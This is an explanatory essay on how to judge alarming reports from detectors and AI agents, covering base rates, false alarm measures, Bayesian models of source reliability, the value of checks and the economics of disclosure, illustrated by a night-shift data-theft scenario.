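# Believing an alarming report from a machine: checkable evidence and past errors

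## What makes an alarming report hard to judge

An alarming report is a message that something harmful is happening or about to happen and calls for a response. Smoke detectors, hospital monitors, tornado sirens and network intrusion detectors all produce such reports, and more recently so do AI systems that write their own messages. The person who receives one usually cannot see the harm herself. She has limited time to judge the report, using the message and what she remembers of earlier messages from the same source.

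Suppose an engineer is working alone at three in the morning when a monitoring program reports that someone is stealing customer data. The report gives no evidence, such as a file name, an account or the address the data are going to, and the program has been wrong before.

She can act on the report, check it, or ignore it. Acting might mean cutting the customer database off from the network, and if nobody was stealing anything, the company has lost a night's business for no reason. Checking is less disruptive but takes time. If the theft is real, data keep leaving while she reads the logs, and she may look in the wrong place and conclude that all is well. Ignoring the message does no harm if it is false, but lets the theft continue if it is true. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, describe the same dilemma in a security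 operations centre, where staff watch an organisation's networks. The staff can investigate an alarm and perhaps waste the time, or ignore it and perhaps let a breach through. No blanket rule resolves the dilemma. A firm that acts on every signal from its intrusion detector pays for many false alarms, as *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out, while a firm that ignores the signals gets no benefit from the detector.

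In 2013, the American retailer Target ignored an alarm about a real attack. Intruders had put malware on its network to collect customers' card details, and a $1.6 million detection tool that Target had installed months earlier caught the malware. Staff in Bangalore escalated the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. Target's security staff had also switched off the tool's ability to delete malicious files automatically. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), which recounts the case, treats that setting as normal, since most security teams distrust their tools too much to let them interrupt the business unsupervised. Failing to act looks plainly bad in hindsight, but whether it was unreasonable at the time depends on how many similar alarms the team was receiving and how many of those were true.

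### Four outcomes and one threshold

A harmful event is either happening or not, and the alarm either sounds or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes. A *hit* is an alarm during a real event, and a *miss* is a real event without an alarm. A *false alarm* is an alarm when no event is happening. In a *correct silence*, there is neither an event nor an alarm.

No one can tune an alarm to avoid both kinds of error, because harmful and harmless events often look alike. Suppose the engineer's program measures how many gigabytes leave the customer database each hour and sounds an alarm when the figure passes a limit. A thief in a hurry moves a lot of data, but so does the nightly backup, and a patient thief moves no more than an ordinary user. With a limit of 50 gigabytes, the program misses the patient thief. With a limit of 5, it catches him but also flags the backup and every large export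 by the marketing department. The *Scurich SDT project Final Report* (2022), which deals with decisions such as whom to put on a no-fly list, explains that however accurate a predictive score is, dangerous and harmless people will overlap on it, so any cut-off trades one error against the other. Axelsson (1999) observes in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that, at the extreme, a detector that treats every event as an intrusion misses nothing but is wrong about every harmless event.

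Moving the limit gives the program no new information about thieves. To make fewer errors of both kinds, it needs information that better separates the two groups, such as the address the data are going to.

Some false alarms come from poor design. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) found that intrusion detection rules matching some general feature of malicious behaviour, which people believe widen coverage, add significantly to analysts' workload. A security operations centre that applied better design principles reduced the workload and kept its coverage. But vendors face limited market pressure to reduce false alarms. Alahmadi and colleagues note that vendors compete on how many threats their tools detect, which directs attention to missed threats, while analysts have to clear the false alarms.

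### Why most alarms from a good detector can be false

The *base rate* is how often the event occurs, before anyone considers a report. Suppose data theft is under way on 1 occasion in 1,000. The detector catches 99% of thefts and raises a false alarm on 1% of occasions without theft. Over 100,000 occasions, the four outcomes are as follows.

| | Alarm sounds | Alarm stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
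| Theft under way | 99 hits | 1 miss | 100 |
| No theft | 999 false alarms | 98,901 correct silences | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,098 | 98,902 | 100,000 |

The alarm sounds 1,098 times, and 99 of those alarms are true. That is about 9%. The same result follows from Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

P(theft given alarm) = (0.001 × 0.99) / (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.09

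Axelsson gives the example of a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that 1 person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the 1% of healthy people who wrongly test positive far outnumber the few who have the disease. Most people guess a much higher figure because they ignore how rare the disease is, an error called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson admits that the answer surprised him too.

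Three measures with confusingly similar names describe a detector's alarms. The *false alarm rate* is the share of uneventful occasions on which the system raises an alarm, here 1%. The *false alarm ratio* is the share of all alarms that are false, here 91%. The *positive predictive value* is the share of all alarms that are true, here 9%, or one minus the false alarm ratio. A manufacturer can therefore truthfully advertise a 1% false alarm rate for a system even though 91% of the alarms an engineer receives from it are false. *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (Cazares, 2017) reports that American defence and homeland security papers sometimes use such measures interchangeably. The US National Weather Service long published a "false alarm rate" for tornado warnings, which was 0.76 in 2003 according to *False alarms and close calls*. That figure is a false alarm ratio as defined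 above, because it means that about three in four warnings had no tornado behind them.

Calculating a false alarm rate also requires counting the occasions when nothing was wrong, and sometimes there is no natural way to count them. Cazares gives the example of a device that searches a road for buried bombs. Nobody can count the times it was correctly silent without first deciding whether one occasion is ten metres of road or one centimetre. Operators of such systems instead count false alarms per hour or per kilometre. The engineer's program has the same problem, since an occasion could be an hour, a login or a single line in a log.

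A long list of false alarms does not by itself show that a detector is bad. If the detector in the table were moved, unchanged, to a network where theft is under way on 1 occasion in 10, 92% of its alarms would be true. Even on the original network, an alarm raises the probability of theft ninetyfold, from 0.1% to 9%. A run of false alarms there will probably sway the engineer more than it should. If the alarms are independent, the chance that ten in a row are all false is about 39%.

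Catching more thefts would hardly help, because even if the detector caught every theft, only 9% of its alarms would be true at the same false alarm rate. For half the alarms to be true, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.1%. Axelsson considered a small computer installation that generated a million log records a day, with two intrusions a day leaving ten records each. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, its false alarm rate would have to be as low as 1 in 100,000 harmless records for two thirds of its alarms to be true. With a hundred false alarms a day, only about 2% of its alarms would be true.

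His figures were assumptions, but records from a working network look no better. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, sorted some 14 million alerts from an American supercomputing centre. Successful attacks accounted for 0.01% of them and failed attempts for 27%. Another 49% were what security staff call benign triggers, meaning that the alert correctly reported the activity its rule described, such as a network scan, but the activity was legitimate. The researchers could not explain the remaining 24%. Of 11 successful attacks over four years, only 7 had triggered any alert.

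A report with a harmless cause can be hard to classify as correct or as a false alarm. If last month's message reported a large data transfer that turned out to be a backup, the program was right about the transfer and wrong only if it claimed a theft. The engineer's memory that it "has been wrong before" could refer to a correct report of a harmless transfer or to a false claim of theft, and these have different implications for the program's reliability.

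Even a detector with a low positive predictive value can be useful as the first stage of a longer process. Cazares gives an invented example in which a scanner screens 10,100 items of air cargo, 100 of which contain explosives. The scanner flags 590 items, and 90 of those contain explosives, so 15% of its alarms are true. A slower and more expensive scanner then examines only the flagged items. It raises 108 alarms, of which 88 (81%) are true. It misses two items with explosives, in addition to the ten that the first scanner missed. The engineer who checks a report does the second scanner's job, which is easier than the first scanner's because theft is far more common among the cases that reach her than among cases in general.

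Whether she should act on a 9% probability also depends on how much a shutdown would cost compared with the theft. If cutting off the database costs the company $10,000 and prevents a loss of $1 million when the theft is real, acting is cheaper on average than ignoring the report at any probability above 1%. If shutting down costs nearly as much as the theft would, she needs to be almost certain the theft is real before acting.

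### Three things people mean by trust

To say that the engineer trusts the program may mean that she believes tonight's report and thinks a theft is probably under way. It may mean that she thinks its reports in general follow the truth closely. Or it may mean that she acts on the report by cutting off the database. Any of these can be true without the others. Someone who understands the table above can think highly of the program, give tonight's alarm a 9% chance of being right, and shut the database down anyway. She can also think the program nearly worthless and still believe this report, because a customer has just telephoned to say that his details are for sale. Her opinion of the program affects how far she believes the report, and the report in turn gives her a reason to revise that opinion.

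Conduct is the easiest of the three to observe, but it is a poor guide to the other two. Cazares recalls that somebody on an American warship off Bahrain in 1987 had turned off an audible radar alarm because its frequent beeping bothered him. The operator was looking away when the system flashed a warning of an approaching Iraqi jet, and the attack killed 37 sailors. Nothing in the account suggests that anyone disbelieved the alarm.

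People can also make the right decision for the wrong reason. Moosmann and colleagues showed 12 analysts six cases of alarms from their own security operations centre and asked whether each alarm was true or false, and why. The analysts got the verdict right 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations matched the actual cause. Neither expertise nor confidence was related to how accurately an analyst explained the alarms. The percentages are rough because the study covered only 12 people at one centre, but the gap is wide enough that correct decisions should not be taken as proof of correct understanding.

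Researchers who study alarms divide conduct further into compliance and reliance. *Compliance* is taking the action an alarm calls for when it sounds, and *reliance* is taking no precautions while the alarm system is silent. The engineer complies when she cuts off the database at three in the morning, and she relies on the program on every quiet night when she does not read the logs herself. Meyer (2001) proposed the distinction in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, after an experiment with students in a simulated production plant, and developed it in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*.

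Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, explain that compliance should depend on the positive predictive value, and reliance on the share of silences that are correct. In the table those figures are 9% and almost 100%, so the engineer has good reason to doubt the alarm when it sounds and to relax when it doesn't. But in their experiment, participants relied less on a system's all-clear when more of its alarms were false, even though the all-clear was just as accurate. False alarms can also weaken or slow the response to later alarms, which is called the cry-wolf effect.

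### What the engineer can check

A *checkable claim* is one that the receiver can test with reasonable effort, without relying on the source's word. If the message says that data are now leaving the customer database for an outside address, the engineer can look at the outgoing traffic and know within minutes. If it says that the thief will publish the data on Friday, she can't find out whether that is true until Friday, too late to guide her decision tonight. And if it says that someone copied the records last year and erased every trace, there may be nothing for her to examine, now or later.

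Which of these descriptions fits a claim depends partly on who receives it and when. The engineer cannot test the claim, and a colleague who could test it in five minutes using the traffic records is asleep. At the supercomputing centre, Yang and colleagues found that the discovery of attacks followed the analysts' working hours more closely than the attacks themselves did, and that staff needed 53 days on average to investigate and understand an attack. Checking whether data are leaving right now can be quick even when understanding the whole attack takes weeks.

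So far the source has been a fixed alarm, which shows the same message each time its rule applies, so somebody can count how often that message was right. An AI agent is a program built on a language model that chooses its own steps and writes its own messages, and its record is harder to use. The agent may have reported a failing disk last week and a theft tonight, and its accuracy about disks is a poor guide to its accuracy about thefts. Fixed alarms also tend to lack supporting detail, and the analysts whom Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed complained of alarms that came without explanation or context. An agent can supply that detail. Its message might name the stolen file, the account and the minute the copying began. But a mistaken agent can write all of this just as fluently about a theft that never happened. The file name helps the engineer if she can check the access log to see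 whether anyone touched the file.

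## How belief in a report and trust in its source should change together

When the monitoring program reports a theft, the engineer has to revise her opinions of both the theft and the program. The report is some evidence of a theft, so she should think a theft more likely than before. But thefts are rare, and a faulty program would also report thefts, so the same report may be a reason to trust the program less. Because she is certain neither that the program works nor that nobody is stealing, she can't simply believe the report or dismiss it as an error.

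In *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann give a well-known model of how to revise belief in a report and trust in its source together. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, concede that the model represents unreliable sources unrealistically, but defend it as a minimal model for someone who knows almost nothing about how a source produces its reports.

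### A source that is either right or random

The model needs three numbers:

- *h*, the probability of the claim before the report arrives
- *r*, the probability that the source is reliable
- *a*, the probability that an unreliable source would send this report anyway

In this model, a reliable source reports a theft whenever there is one, and only then. An unreliable source's reports are unrelated to the truth, as if someone tossed a coin to decide whether to send them.

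Suppose a competitor lost its customer data last week, so the engineer puts the chance of a theft tonight at 1%, ten times the earlier figure. Assume for now that the program is new and has no record. She gives it an even chance of being reliable (r = 0.5) and sets a at 0.5, Bovens and Hartmann's default. Over 100,000 nights like this one, she could expect the following.

| | Nights | Nights with a report of theft |
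|---|---|---|
| Reliable program, theft | 500 | 500 |
| Reliable program, no theft | 49,500 | 0 |
| Unreliable program, theft | 500 | 250 |
| Unreliable program, no theft | 49,500 | 24,750 |
| Total | 100,000 | 25,500 |

A theft is under way on 750 of the 25,500 nights with a report, or about 2.9%. The program is reliable on 500 of them, or about 2%. So the report should nearly triple her belief in a theft while cutting her trust in the program from 50% to 2%. Belief ends slightly above trust because an unreliable program is sometimes right by luck. In general:

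belief after the report = h(r + a(1 − r)) / (hr + a(1 − r))

trust after the report = hr / (hr + a(1 − r))

Both fractions have the same denominator, the chance of receiving the report. The report arrives either because the claim is true and the source is reliable, or because the source is unreliable and sends it whether or not the claim is true.

If a is instead 0.001, an unreliable program would report a theft on only 1 night in 1,000. The reliable program still sends its 500 reports, but the unreliable one sends only about 50, so belief and trust both come to about 91%. The engineer should now be fairly sure that a theft is under way, even though thefts are as rare as before and she began with the same doubts about the program.

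Biedermann, in *Distinguishing exogenously and endogenously defined reliability from individual report accuracy*, applies the model to forensic evidence and measures a report's strength by its *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. Here the ratio is (r + a(1 − r)) / (a(1 − r)), or 3 in the first case and 1,001 in the second. But a is also the hardest of the three numbers to set. Biedermann doubts that anyone could design an experiment to measure it, because it concerns what an untrustworthy source would do on one particular occasion. The model is for sources that nobody has tested. If somebody has tested the detector properly, the engineer can use its measured hit rate and false alarm rate instead of r and a.

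What exactly the source reports also matters. The program may report a theft, or it may report only that a large transfer has left the network and leave the engineer to draw the conclusion. Biedermann's example of the second kind is an examiner's report that two fingermarks have matching features. If 5% of marks from different people would match in the same way, the likelihood ratio for a common origin can't exceed 20, however reliable the examiner is. Likewise, if large transfers happen on 5% of harmless nights, a perfectly reliable report of one raises a 1% chance of theft to at most about 17%.

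### When an alarm should raise trust

A reliable source sends the report exactly when the claim is true, so it sends it with probability h. An unreliable source sends it with probability a. The report is evidence for whichever kind of source is more likely to send it, so trust rises only when h is greater than a. How much the engineer trusted the program beforehand doesn't affect whether trust rises or falls.

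This test is hard to pass for a source that raises alarms freely. If theft has a 1% chance on any night, an unconfirmed alarm raises trust in a program only if the program would sound on fewer than 1 night in 100 if it were unreliable. For a harm with a chance of 1 in 10,000, it would have to sound on fewer than 1 night in 10,000. If the program would sound every night if it were unreliable (a = 1), its first alarm raises belief in a theft from 1% to 2% and lowers trust from 50% to 1%, and later alarms hardly change belief in a theft.

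Quiet nights, by contrast, should raise the engineer's trust in a program that would sound an alarm on half of all nights if it were unreliable. If she treats each quiet night as a report that no theft is happening, ten in a row raise her trust from 50% to 99.9%, and an alarm on the eleventh should make her about 95% sure of a theft. So she needs to know both the program's past alarms and how many nights passed without one.

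A claim can be very improbable without casting any doubt on its source. *The lottery paradox*, a forum post, gives the example of Yovanni, who tells the truth 99% of the time and announces that Xavier has won a lottery with odds of about a million to one. If Yovanni names people at random when he lies, a lie is no more likely to name Xavier than Xavier was to win. In the model, h then equals a, trust in Yovanni stays at 99%, and the probability that Xavier won rises to 99%. But if Yovanni always names Xavier when he lies, the announcement is about 10,000 times more likely to be a lie than the truth. McGrew (2025), in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*, argues more generally that a claim improbable only because it is specific doesn't lower the credibility of the witness.

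An AI agent can write detailed messages that name a file, an account and a minute. Such detail makes a claim less probable in advance, but a mistaken agent is also less likely to have given exactly those details. If both probabilities fall by the same factor, the detail doesn't change how much to trust the agent. If a mistaken agent would tend to name the customer table because it is the obvious thing to steal, a message naming that table deserves less credit than its precision suggests.

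### Several sources that agree

The engineer's trust in the program can recover from 2%. McGrew shows that agreement between independent witnesses can restore the credibility that one of them lost by making an improbable claim. If more programs, each with r and a at 0.5, independently report the same theft, the engineer's belief in it goes from 2.9% with one program to 8%, 21%, 45%, 71% and 88% with six. Her trust in the first program goes from 2% to 6%, 14%, 30%, 47% and 59%, passing its original 50% only with the sixth report. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020), in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, found the same fall and recovery in people's judgements.

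When several witnesses agree, an odd story can be more believable than an ordinary one. Bovens and Hartmann (2003) discuss this "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning in *Testimony*. Several unreliable witnesses might all name the usual suspect, but they are unlikely to independently make up the same strange detail.

How much agreement between sources should raise belief in a report and trust in the sources depends on whether the sources are independent. Madsen and colleagues give the example of three economists who each predict a crash and turn out to work for the same company. Once the listener learns this, she should believe the prediction less and trust the economists less too. Similarly, when two monitoring programs read the same corrupted log, their agreement adds very little support for the report.

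### A source whose word counts against the claim

In Bovens and Hartmann's model, the worst source knows nothing, so its reports never make a claim less likely. Olsson and Angere proposed a model in which a source's reports can make a claim less likely. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, call such a source *anti-reliable* and give the example of a used-car dealer whose praise of one car is a reason to prefer the other. A machine can be anti-reliable too. Merdes and colleagues mention an instrument with the ends of its scale swapped, so that it reads "hot" when it is cold.

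In this model the receiver considers every possible accuracy x, from 0 (always wrong) to 1 (always right), and spreads her trust over them. If M is the average of that spread, then:

belief after the report = hM / (hM + (1 − h)(1 − M))

The report doesn't change belief in the claim when M, the source's expected accuracy, is 0.5, and it lowers that belief when M is below 0.5. Each report also changes how much weight the receiver gives to each accuracy the source might have. The receiver multiplies the weight on each accuracy x by xh + (1 − x)(1 − h), where h is the probability of the claim before the report. This is the chance that a source of that accuracy would send the report. When the claim is improbable, the multiplication shifts weight towards the low accuracies.

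Suppose the engineer starts out mildly trusting, with an average estimate of 67% for the program's reliability. The program reports something she had given a 1% chance. Her belief in it rises to 2%, and her average estimate of the program's reliability falls to about 50%. The next night, the program reports something unrelated that she had also given a 1% chance, and the average falls to about 40%. A third such report lowers her belief in its claim from 1% to about 0.7%, even though nobody has shown that any of the three reports was false.

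It would be strange to treat a smoke detector this way. The model reaches this result because it assumes that a source is equally accurate about true and false claims, which implies that a source that keeps asserting rare things must be wrong most of the time. For an ordinary alarm, it is more sensible to assume, as Bovens and Hartmann do, that a fault makes it sound at random. Anti-reliability is a better assumption when there is a specific reason for it, such as reversed wiring or a sender who gains from misleading people.

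### What happened when researchers compared the models

Merdes and colleagues tested both models by simulation. In each run, a source sent ten reports about a single claim, and the receiver revised her belief and her trust after each one. The researchers varied the source's true accuracy and the claim's base rate from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and ran each combination 1,000 times. They scored the final belief by its squared distance from the truth. For comparison, they added one receiver who knew the source's accuracy and another whose trust stayed fixed at 66%.

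When the receivers began with no idea whether the claim was true, the two models gave almost identical results, and neither did much better than never revising trust. Neither model enabled receivers to detect a source that was systematically wrong, although Olsson and Angere's model allows for such sources. A receiver who starts out mildly trusting believes the first false reports, so the later ones agree with what she already believes. If she starts out with no opinion of the source (M = 0.5), she learns nothing from it.

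Giving the Olsson model the base rate improved its estimates of the source's accuracy, at least where the claim was very common or very rare. But it improved the model's beliefs about the claim only a little, and mostly when the source was usually wrong. With an accurate source and an extreme base rate, the model did worse than it did with fixed trust, because the receiver relied heavily on the base rate and practically ignored the reports. This is a concern for alarms, because a good detector of a rare harm is an accurate source with an extreme base rate.

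Part of the trouble is that the simulated receivers treated each new report separately, starting from the belief and trust they had after the last one. Suppose the new program reports the same theft twice, and that an unreliable program would decide what to report by a new coin toss each time. Considering both reports together, the engineer should put the probability of the theft at 4.8% and the probability that the program is reliable at 3.8%. If she treats them separately, she gets 3.1% and 0.1%. She has ignored the fact that if the program is reliable, its first report was true, so its second should not surprise her.

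The correct method avoids this, but it requires her to remember every report and recalculate from the beginning each time. Merdes and colleagues also object that her initial guess about the source's reliability keeps influencing the result however many reports arrive. They conclude that neither model can establish how reliable a source is when nobody has a record of its past successes. However, Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, identify conditions in which people who misjudge the quality of their evidence still reach accurate beliefs.

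### Does this entrench what people already believe?

In both models, trust in a source falls when it reports something surprising, and what is surprising depends on the receiver. Suppose a colleague of the engineer's has been worried about theft for weeks and puts the chance at 60%. After the same report from the same new program, he puts the chance of theft at 82% and his trust in the program at 55%, while the engineer's figures are 2.9% and 2%. If the program next reports a fault that both of them consider 10% likely, his estimate rises to 27% and hers stays at about 10%. They now disagree about the fault, even though they began with the same estimate of it, had the same evidence and initially trusted the program equally.

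If this happens many times, it could split a group. Collins and colleagues note that simulated societies based on the Olsson and Angere model typically divide into opposing camps over time, as each side comes to treat what the other says as evidence that the opposite is true.

Henderson and Gebharter, in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*, reply that prior opinions should clearly play some role in how people revise their beliefs. Anyone who calls the result biased therefore needs to explain what unbiased revision would look like. This seems right as far as it goes, and the base-rate calculation requires a prior. The engineer's 1% prior is harmless if it comes from records of actual thefts and she later finds out whether the report was true. But if it is a guess and she never investigates reports from sources she distrusts, she will never discover that one of those reports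 was true.

### Learning from a record

Comparing a source's past reports with what happened gives better evidence about the source. Merdes and colleagues give the example of pregnancy tests, where everyone eventually finds out whether the test was right. Madsen and colleagues point out that the villagers in "The Boy Who Cried Wolf" had this kind of evidence too. They could see there was no wolf, so they weren't merely judging the boy by how unlikely wolves were.

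Bovens and Hartmann's basic model handles such a record badly because it assumes that a reliable source never errs, so a single confirmed false alarm would permanently reduce trust to zero. Estimating what share of the source's alarms are true is more useful. If the engineer starts by treating every share from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then after t true alarms and f false ones, the probability that the next alarm is true is (t + 1) / (t + f + 2). For a program that has raised 1 true alarm and 9 false ones, that is 2/12, or about 17%.

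The raw share of true alarms is 10%. The estimate is higher because starting at 50% has the same effect as adding one true alarm and one false one. This effect shrinks as alarms accumulate, and with 10 true and 90 false alarms the estimate would be 11%. With as few alarms as the engineer has, the starting point still matters, and 50% is high when the harm is rare. If she started at the 2.9% she had for an unknown program, and gave that figure the same weight of two alarms, her estimate would be about 9%.

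Even 9% is three times the probability she should give to a report from a program with no record. Being right one time in ten is impressive when the event has a 1% chance, even though it sounds worse than having no record.

The 17% is an estimate of the program's positive predictive value, so it already includes the base rate, and multiplying it by 1% would count the base rate twice. But the engineer should revise the 17% if thefts become more or less common than they were when the program built up its record.

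### When to discount old errors

A record of past alarms is useful only if tonight's alarm resembles them. Suppose the vendor replaced the detection software after eight of the nine false alarms, and the one true alarm came later. The current software's record is then one true alarm and one false alarm, so the estimate is 50% instead of 17%. With so little data, that is hardly more than the starting point, but the old software's eight errors are no longer a good reason to ignore the new software.

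Often only part of the program has changed. The vendor has rewritten one rule, or an AI agent runs on a newer model but reads the same logs. The engineer can then count each old alarm as a fraction of a new one. If all ten alarms came before the change and she counts each as half, she has 0.5 true and 4.5 false, and the estimate is 21%. She has to choose the fraction by judgement and apply it to the old successes as well as the old errors. If she discounted only the errors, every software update would make the program look more reliable, even if it hadn't improved.

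Other kinds of error, such as false warnings about failing disks, also deserve less weight, unless they and the false reports of theft share a cause, like a corrupted log that the program uses for both.

Biedermann warns that an error rate from past tests does not by itself give the probability that a particular report is accurate. Someone has to judge whether the present case is similar enough to the tested ones. No past alarm matches a new one in every respect, so an engineer who insists on a perfect match will have no record to use. Biedermann describes a pragmatic approach of starting with the old rates and adjusting from there.

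### When a doubtful claim justifies action

Even after careful calculation, the engineer will often find that a claim is probably false. She may still have good reason to act on it, as in the earlier example of the database shutdown. If responding costs C whether or not the claim is true, and prevents a loss of L when it is true, she should act when the probability that the claim is true exceeds C / L.

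Suppose locking one account until morning costs $100 and would avert a loss of $10,000. Locking it is worthwhile if the chance of that loss is above 1%. Before the report, the chance was 1%, so she had no reason to prefer either course. At 2.9%, ignoring the report costs $294 on average and locking the account costs $100, so she should lock it. Over 100 such reports, she would spend $10,000 and avert about $29,000 in losses, although about 97 of her responses would be unnecessary.

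The same belief can justify one response and not another. Shutting down the whole database might cost $5,000, which raises the threshold to 50%. The 91% claim exceeds that, but the 2.9% claim is far below it. L includes only the loss that responding would still prevent. If half the data is already gone, L falls to $5,000 and the threshold for locking the account rises to 2%.

A dishonest sender can exploit the rule by threatening a large loss. A threatened loss of $10 million would lower the threshold for a $100 response to 0.001%, which almost any claim passes. So the engineer has to estimate the loss herself instead of taking it from the message. She should also ask who gains if she responds. A sender who profits from the response would send the message whether or not it was true, which makes a close to 1. If she gives such a sender a 1% chance of being reliable, the message raises the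 probability of a claim from 1% to only 1.01%.

People can lose a lot of money acting on claims they hardly believe. Levy (2025), in *Betting on Scams*, argues that victims of far-fetched scams often think the story is very likely false but bet on it anyway, much as people buy lottery tickets. He recounts the case of Eve, a lonely woman who met "Michael" on a dating app. Michael claimed to be a soldier with a box of gold bars, and she sent him £1,200 so he could travel to join her. Most of the messages she received offered something attractive, but the last was a threat from people claiming to be kidnappers, who said they would kill Michael unless she paid about £10,000. Eve went to the police, who searched for his photographs online and showed her that he was a fraud.

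## What it should mean that a claim can or cannot be checked

The police exposed "Michael" without having to judge whether he sounded sincere. The engineer can likewise test a report of theft by looking at the outgoing traffic.

### What a check adds

Suppose that looking at the traffic would confirm 90% of real thefts and wrongly confirm 5% of false reports, because some harmless transfers look like theft. The likelihood ratio of a confirmation is then 0.90 / 0.05, or 18.

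After the report from the new program, the engineer put the chance of a theft at 2.9%, or odds of 1 to 33. If she finds confirmation, the odds rise by a factor of 18 to 18 to 33, which is a probability of 18/51, or about 35%. If she finds nothing, the likelihood ratio is 0.10 / 0.95, and the probability falls to about 0.3%.

Even after a good check confirms the theft, then, probably nobody is stealing anything. On the 25,500 nights with a report in the earlier example, the check would confirm 675 real thefts and about 1,240 false reports. If a second check with the same error rates also confirmed the theft, the probability of theft would rise from 35% to 91%, provided the two checks' errors were independent. A confirmation also raises the probability that the program is reliable, from 2% to about 24% in Bovens and Hartmann's model.

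The 5% must be the error rate for this program's false reports, which may differ from the error rate for traffic in general. If a corrupted log made the program report a theft, and the engineer reads the same log, she will see the same nonexistent transfer. If that happened with 60% of false reports, the likelihood ratio would be only 1.5, and a confirmation would raise her belief from 2.9% to about 4%.

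### When to check before acting

As before, C is the cost of responding and L the loss that responding prevents. Let p be the probability that the claim is true and K the price of a check. Acting at once costs C. If the check is instant and never wrong, checking first costs K every time and C only when the claim is true, or K + pC on average. So checking first is cheaper than acting at once when

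K < (1 − p)C

The right-hand side is what she would waste on average by responding to false reports. For the $100 account lock at 2.9%, it is about $97.

This assumes that she would act without the check. If she would otherwise ignore the report, the check is worth buying only if it costs less than p(L − C), because its only benefit is the thefts it catches. At a probability of 2.9%, she wouldn't shut down the database for $5,000 to save $10,000. A perfect check is then worth about $147 to her, far less than the $4,850 the first formula would give.

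An imperfect check is worth less. With the 90% and 5% rates, checking before locking the account saves only about $63 on average, because the check occasionally misses a theft. The same check is worth nothing for the database shutdown. Even a confirmation would leave her only 35% confident, below the 50% she needs, so she would do the same thing whatever she found.

Checks also take time. Suppose a real thief could take another $1,000 worth of data during the twenty minutes she spends reading logs. If the chance of a theft is 2.9%, the delay costs about $29 on average, and a perfect check is still worth buying for up to $68. If the chance is 50%, the delay costs $500 on average, five times the cost of locking the account. She should lock it first, read the logs, and unlock it if she finds nothing. The same order makes sense for any response that is easy to undo.

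### Why an offer of evidence counts before anyone looks

Suppose the message names the line in the access log where the copying began. That detail can be a reason to believe the report even before the engineer opens the log, because a sender who knew the claim was false would gain little by directing her to a line that isn't there.

Economists worked out this idea for sellers who know more than their customers. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of closed boxes of up to 100 apples. The seller can say as little as he likes, but he can't lie, because anyone can count the apples afterwards. If he says a box holds at least six apples, it must hold exactly six, because if it held seven he would have said so and charged more. If he says nothing, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty. A seller who understands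 this does best to state the true number.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) explains why economists call this "unraveling". The sender with the best information discloses it, so the audience thinks less of everyone who stays silent. That gives the sender with the second-best information a reason to disclose, and so on.

In a similar model from *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981), a salesman can hide any of his data but can't misreport them. The buyer assumes that anything missing is unfavourable, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", so the salesman does best to reveal everything. Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time for only a few items. The salesman shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the weakest one shown. Similarly, if an engineer has time for only three log entries and a sender who is trying to convince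 her picks three unimpressive ones, the sender probably has nothing stronger.

Grossman considers warranties for claims that cost too much to verify. A buyer can't easily judge how well a car is built but can see whether it breaks down, so the maker can promise to pay if it does. In his model, buyers have reason to suspect a car sold with less than a full warranty. A security vendor could similarly offer to pay for any shutdown caused by a false alarm. A refusal would be some evidence against its alarms, though the vendor might also refuse for fear that customers would carelessly shut things down at its expense.

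People are less suspicious of silence than these models assume. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, ran a game in which a sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and either revealed it or kept quiet. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more for high ones. In theory, every sender with a number above 1 should reveal it. Among 324 participants, about 95% of senders with a 4 or 5 did so, but most senders with a 2 kept quiet. Senders with a 2 earned more by keeping quiet, because receivers guessed too high when they heard nothing.

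Each participant played 45 rounds, and behaviour came to match the theoretical prediction only in the group that learned the true number after every round. Telling another group late in the session how often senders disclosed each number did not produce the same result. Someone who receives alarms and rarely finds out which were true has less to learn from than either group.

### When missing evidence proves little

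The disclosure argument applies to senders who choose what to show. A fixed alarm prints the same sentence every time, so a missing file name is no evidence about whether tonight's alarm is true. When the sender does choose, the weight of an offer of evidence depends on how often true reports include one and how often false reports do. The table uses invented figures, starts from the engineer's 2.9%, and gives her belief before she examines anything.

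| | True reports with evidence | False reports with evidence | Belief if the sender offers evidence | Belief if the sender offers none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence is common and hard to fake | 80% | 5% | 33% | 0.6% |
| Honest senders often have none | 30% | 5% | 15% | 2.2% |
| Anyone can invent it | 80% | 80% | 2.9% | 2.9% |

In the second row, an offer of evidence still counts for a lot, but its absence hardly matters, because an honest program may have seen a large transfer on a network that keeps no detailed logs. Milgrom acknowledges that his model lets the buyer verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know", which is rarely possible. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information whose release wouldn't hurt the firm's earnings. If investors can't tell whether a manager has any news, a manager with bad news can pass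 for one with none.

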